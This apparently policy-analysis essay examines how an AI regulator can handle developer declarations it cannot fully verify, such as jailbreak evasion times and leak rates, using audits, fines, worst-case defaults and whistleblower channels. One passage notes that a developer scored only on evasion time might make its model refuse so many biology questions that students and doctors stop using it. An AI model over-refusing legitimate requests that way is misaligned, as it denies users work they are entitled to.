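An auditor sees the records that exist, but employees may know that a record is missing or that someone changed it. Falsifying a ban log or hiding a jailbreak report usually takes several people. If 20 employees know about it and each has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64%, assuming they decide independently. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 18%.

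State laws protect such employees unevenly. In Illinois, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the reporting employee every month and give directors and officers a summary every quarter. Covered employees can also call a hotline at the attorney general's office, but only the attorney general can enforce the law. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

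Employees also need to be able to talk to auditors directly, because an internal channel is of limited use if the problem involves the managers who run it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators.

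If that fear is common, auditors will learn less from interviews than their access levels should allow, even at a company with complete records. A regulator could require every audit contract to name the auditors staff may speak to without permission and to list the kinds of information staff may share. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes, at its highest level, paying rewards to employees who reveal undisclosed computing or theft. Rewards could attract false claims, so auditors would need to check each tip against logs before acting on it.

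## What to do with an input that cannot be fully checked

Even with auditors inside the company, some values will reach the regulator unconfirmed. The regulator can't leave them out, because omitting a leak rate amounts to assuming it is 100%, and omitting an evasion time amounts to assuming it is zero. It can accept the figure the developer declares, discount it according to how well somebody has checked it, or assume the worst until the developer proves otherwise.

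### One declaration under three rules

Suppose the developer in the example of 200 novices declares an evasion time of 150 hours. If the regulator accepts that figure, the estimated uplift is 1.40 successful attacks a year. If it assumes the worst, it enters zero hours and the uplift is 3.06, the same as for a model without safeguards. Discounting the declared time gives an uplift between the two. The percentages in this table are invented, and the uplift figures assume that the chance of success rises linearly between the values in the example.

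| Evidence for the 150 hours | Credit | Hours entered | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 3.06 |
| A signed declaration | 20% | 30 | 2.68 |
| Auditors have read the developer's red-team reports | 60% | 90 | 2.02 |
| An outside red team has measured it | 100% | 150 | 1.40 |

No regulator is known to have published a scale like this for AI. The scale also has a serious flaw: a developer that knows the discount can cancel it by declaring more hours. A developer that wants credit for 150 hours on a signature alone can declare 750. Honest developers would then look worse than dishonest ones. A cap on the credit for unproved hours would limit the inflation, but every developer would declare enough hours to reach the cap.

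Discounts work better for uncertainty that comes from measurement. In the access check that 3 of 60 invented applicants passed, the measured pass rate was 5%, but a cautious regulator would enter 14%, the top of the confidence interval. This raises the uplift from 0.07 to about 0.20. The developer can't lower that figure by arguing, but it can pay for a larger test that narrows the range.

If assessors assume the worst for several inputs at once, a company that proves neither its evasion time nor its leak rate gets the same score as one that has published its model's weights.

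### Why assuming the worst can draw out the truth

The case for such a harsh rule comes from a result that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. As Dranove and Jin (2010) summarize it in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, if sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost, they will all do so, because buyers assume that a seller who stays silent has the worst product.

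Suppose five developers have evasion times of 300, 150, 40, 10 and 0 hours, and the regulator initially assigns the average, 100 hours, to any developer that stays silent. The two best developers gain by proving their figures. The average of the other three is then about 17 hours, so the developer with 40 hours also gains by proving its figure. That leaves an average of 5 hours, so the developer with 10 hours does the same. Only the developer with 0 hours stays silent, and the regulator now knows all five values. Economists call this unravelling.

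A regulator that enters zero for every unproved value skips the intermediate steps and avoids a weakness of ordinary markets, where buyers are often too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Similarly, according to Dranove and Jin, restaurants have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until regulations forced them to. A regulator can build the zero into its formula, so the result doesn't depend on how suspicious anyone is.

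Grossman and Milgrom assume that a seller can withhold evidence but can't fake it, so a developer's signed statement is not enough to justify replacing an input's worst-case value. The developer has to let an outside red team attack the system or open its records to an auditor.

The result must also have consequences for the developer. Suppose the regulator allows public release only if the uplift is below 2. The developer then has a strong reason to prove its evasion time, but only up to about 92 hours, where the uplift falls to 2. It may not prove the other 58 hours, so the regulator would still overestimate the risk. To learn the full figure, the regulator would have to reward proof beyond that point, for example with fewer inspections.

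### Where the argument breaks down

Dranove and Jin cite work from the early 1980s showing that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose. Suppose proving an evasion time costs €1 million, and each proved hour earns a developer €10,000 by letting it sell to more customers. A developer whose safeguards last 90 hours would spend €1 million to gain €900,000, so it proves nothing and the regulator enters zero hours. The fixed cost is a greater burden on small companies, since a company with ten times the sales might gain €9 million from the same 90 hours.

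One response is a less precise certificate. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on certification, argues that when tests are costly, a pass or fail can give the public more information than exact scores, because mediocre firms have more reason to take a test that gives them the same grade as better ones. In the example, the regulator could certify that safeguards last "at least 80 hours" and enter the average for everyone who passes, 150 hours, in its risk model. The developer with 90 hours would then gain €1.5 million and take the test. But the regulator would be crediting that developer with 60 hours it doesn't have, and would have to weigh wider participation against such errors. If the regulator instead entered the certified minimum of 80 hours, the developer would gain only €800,000 and would not take the test. Paying for the tests out of a levy on all developers avoids this trade-off.

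Economists have also shown that compulsory disclosure can be wasteful when cost is the only reason for not disclosing. But that result is about buyers and sellers, and the people a misuse attack harms are usually neither.

The developer may not know the value of an input. Nobody knows how many people want to build a weapon, so a regulator that assumed the highest imaginable number until a developer proved otherwise would penalize every company for something none of them could fix. But if the developer could measure a value, such as how long it takes to evade its safeguards, and hasn't, assuming the worst is reasonable and gives it a reason to start measuring. If the regulator instead excused companies that said they didn't know, a company with a bad result could hide it by claiming not to know.

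The rule also fails if the assumed value is more favorable than the true one. Suppose the regulator entered an industry average of 150 hours when a developer reported no figure. A developer whose safeguards last 10 hours would then withhold its figure, and the regulator would estimate an uplift of 1.40 when the real one is 2.96. The nuclear regulator's use of industry averages avoids this problem as long as plant operators can't choose between the average and their own data.

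Sometimes a favourable assumption is hard to notice. If a developer doesn't report how many people use its business customers' products, and the regulator counts only the users it knows about, the missing users lower the estimate. Each input therefore needs an explicit value for missing proof:

| Input | Value without proof | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard effectiveness | 0% | Penalizes small companies that can't afford a test |
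| Jailbreak resistance | Zero hours | Also penalizes small companies |
| Access restrictions | A leak rate of 100% | Treats an honest vetted programme like open access |
| User counts | The highest credible outside estimate | There is no natural maximum, so the regulator has to choose the estimate |
| Deployment context | Internet access and every tool the model can use | Overstates the risk of simple products, such as a shop's chatbot |

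### Random audits and fines

Proof of every value from every developer, every few months, would be expensive. The regulator can accept some declarations, check a random few and fine developers for false ones. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. Someone who weighs gains against losses will break a rule if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If *G* is what the developer gains from a false declaration, *q* the probability of an audit and *F* the fine, lying doesn't pay when

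*q* × *F* ≥ *G*

Suppose a developer gains €50 million by overstating a safeguard, perhaps because it can launch a product earlier, and the probability of an audit is 0.2. The fine has to be at least €50 million ÷ 0.2 = €250 million for the expected fine to cancel the gain.

This assumes that the developer keeps the €50 million even when caught, and that every audit finds the lie. If the regulator can take back the €50 million as well, a fine of €200 million is enough. If the developer keeps it and auditors notice only half of false declarations, the fine has to double from €250 million to €500 million. Because the regulator doesn't know the developer's gain, it should set the fine on the high side.

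In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied contracts in which only one party sees the outcome and the other has to pay to verify it, as when a borrower reports that business is bad and he can't repay. In his basic case, the lender checks only the reports that would let the borrower pay less. By the same logic, a regulator would audit only the declarations that lower the risk estimate. It wouldn't need to check a declared evasion time of zero, because the developer has nothing to gain from lying about it.

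The regulator should choose which values to audit after the developer has declared them. If a company declares ten values a year and auditors check two at random, each value has a 20% chance of being checked, at about a fifth of the cost of checking all ten. A company that falsified all ten would be caught.

In the EU, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's online copy of the AI Act's *Article 101* lists supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information among the grounds, whether the provider does so intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover below about €8.3 billion, 3% is less than €250 million.

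| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters at a 20% audit rate | Audit rate needed to deter a €50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | €3 million | No rate is enough |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €6 million | No rate is enough |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €30 million | 33% |
| €8.3 billion | €250 million | €50 million | 20% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €120 million | About 8% |

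Even if an audit were certain, it would not deter the company with €1 billion from lying, because the company would still be €20 million ahead after paying the €30 million. If the regulator could also take back the gain, an audit rate of 62.5% would be enough to deter it. The ceiling therefore works best against the largest developers, which probably also have the most to gain from a false figure.

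Actual fines may well be lower. The Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and hear the company before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's powers are also new, dating from August 2 according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The detailed procedure, which also covers independent experts and the company's access to the file, entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

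Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission can require corrective measures as well as fine a company, and that the measures may cost more than the fine. A regulator with a standardized risk model could also stop accepting a dishonest company's unproved declarations. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion saves €55 million a year because the regulator accepts some of its values without proof. Losing that privilege for four years would cost it €220 million. Adding the maximum fine of €30 million gives the €250 million needed. The company could still avoid much of the cost by proving its values, which is what the regulator wants.

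### A disputed declaration in an insurance application

Insurers already calculate risk from declarations that they can't fully check. In spring 2022, the US insurer Travelers sold a $1 million cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer. The application asked whether ICS required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for "administrative or privileged access". ICS answered yes, and its chief executive and a person responsible for its network security signed the application, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

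In May, attackers got into ICS's servers and installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on the servers. On July 6, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy, arguing that it would not have issued the policy had it known.

The court never decided whether the declaration was false. On August 26 the two sides jointly asked it to rescind the policy and declare it void from the beginning, which left ICS with no coverage for the attack or anything else, and the judge entered the order on August 30. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that they agreed to dismiss the case permanently and that each paid its own costs. Travelers might not have won a trial. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that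 Travelers could have struggled to convince a court that answering yes to that question was a statement about servers.

Declarations about AI would have the same wording problem. An officer who signs that "classifiers screen all harmful requests" might mean only requests in the chat product, while the regulator assumes the statement also covers business customers. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers said ICS's application materials did mention servers, along with email and remote access. A regulator should likewise list the systems a declaration covers, so that the signer has to answer for each one.

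The signer may also not know the answer. Bortnick and Meer, in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS*, point out that an average chief executive may lack the skills to fully understand an insurer's technical questions. They advise insurers to scan applicants' systems from outside and run penetration tests before accepting the risk, and applicants to keep evidence for everything they declare. Travelers also had a warning, because ICS had told it about an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password. Travelers accepted ICS's assurance that it had improved its security since.

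Rescission was a weak penalty in Becker's terms. ICS lost its cover but paid Travelers no fine, which left it roughly where it would have been without a policy. Travelers discovered the problem only because of the attack, so a company that gave the same false answer but was never attacked would have kept its cover. An insurer can tolerate this because cancelling the policy saves it from paying the claim. A regulator that discovers a false evasion time after an attack can't undo the harm, so it needs to check beforehand.

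Insurers seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Lawton (2022), in *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations*, expected the case to change how insurers treat applicants' own statements.

### Rules that discourage measurement

A regulator can also require too much disclosure. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that if sellers must disclose everything they learn, and learning is costly, they may choose to learn less. A drug company that has to publish every finding about side effects, for example, might run fewer studies. AI developers could similarly do less red-teaming if they had to report every jailbreak they found.

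At first, assuming the worst gives the developer a reason to test its safeguards, because any proved evasion time is better than zero. Once it has its proof, it has a reason to stop testing. Suppose it has proved 150 hours and needs 92 to stay below the limit. Another month of red-teaming could turn up a faster jailbreak and lose it the right to sell the model, while finding nothing would gain it little.

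The regulator can give test results less credit as they age. If the credited evasion time falls by 10% a month without new testing, 150 hours shrink to about 98 after four months and 89 after five, so the developer has to test again before the end of the fifth month. The regulator should also set a minimum amount of testing, so that a developer can't avoid bad results by testing too little.

Fines can also discourage measurement. A second red team might need only 100 hours where the first needed 150, because its members were luckier. If the regulator treated every shortfall as a false declaration, careful developers would declare less than they measured, which is mostly harmless, but others might measure as little as the law allows. This is a concern under the EU's rule because it covers negligence as well as lies. A regulator could reserve large fines for concealment and for errors too large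 to be due to chance, and waive them for developers who report their own mistakes within a few days.

Developers may also improve only what is scored. Dranove and Jin cite a theoretical result that when firms must disclose one aspect of quality, they may invest in that aspect and cut back on others. They also cite research suggesting that public report cards encouraged some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improved their scores without improving care. An AI developer scored only on biological misuse could neglect its cyber safeguards, and one scored only on evasion time could block so many biology questions that students and doctors stop using the model. Reporting a separate evasion time for each kind of harm, and the number of harmless requests the model refuses, would expose both problems.

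Finally, the developer may show only its best result. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a salesman with a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A sensible buyer would wonder about the charts he left in his bag. Suppose three red teams test the same safeguards, and each is equally likely to report that they took 100, 150 or 200 hours to break. The reports average 150 hours, but the highest of the three averages about 183. A developer that submits only the highest will, on average, overstate its safeguards even if every team is honest.

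Requiring all three results would remove the bias but again give the developer a reason to test less. The regulator can avoid both problems for official tests by assigning the red team itself, registering each test before it starts and entering every result. The developer could keep its own additional tests private, but it would still have to fix and report any working jailbreaks they uncover, and would not risk a fine for reporting them.
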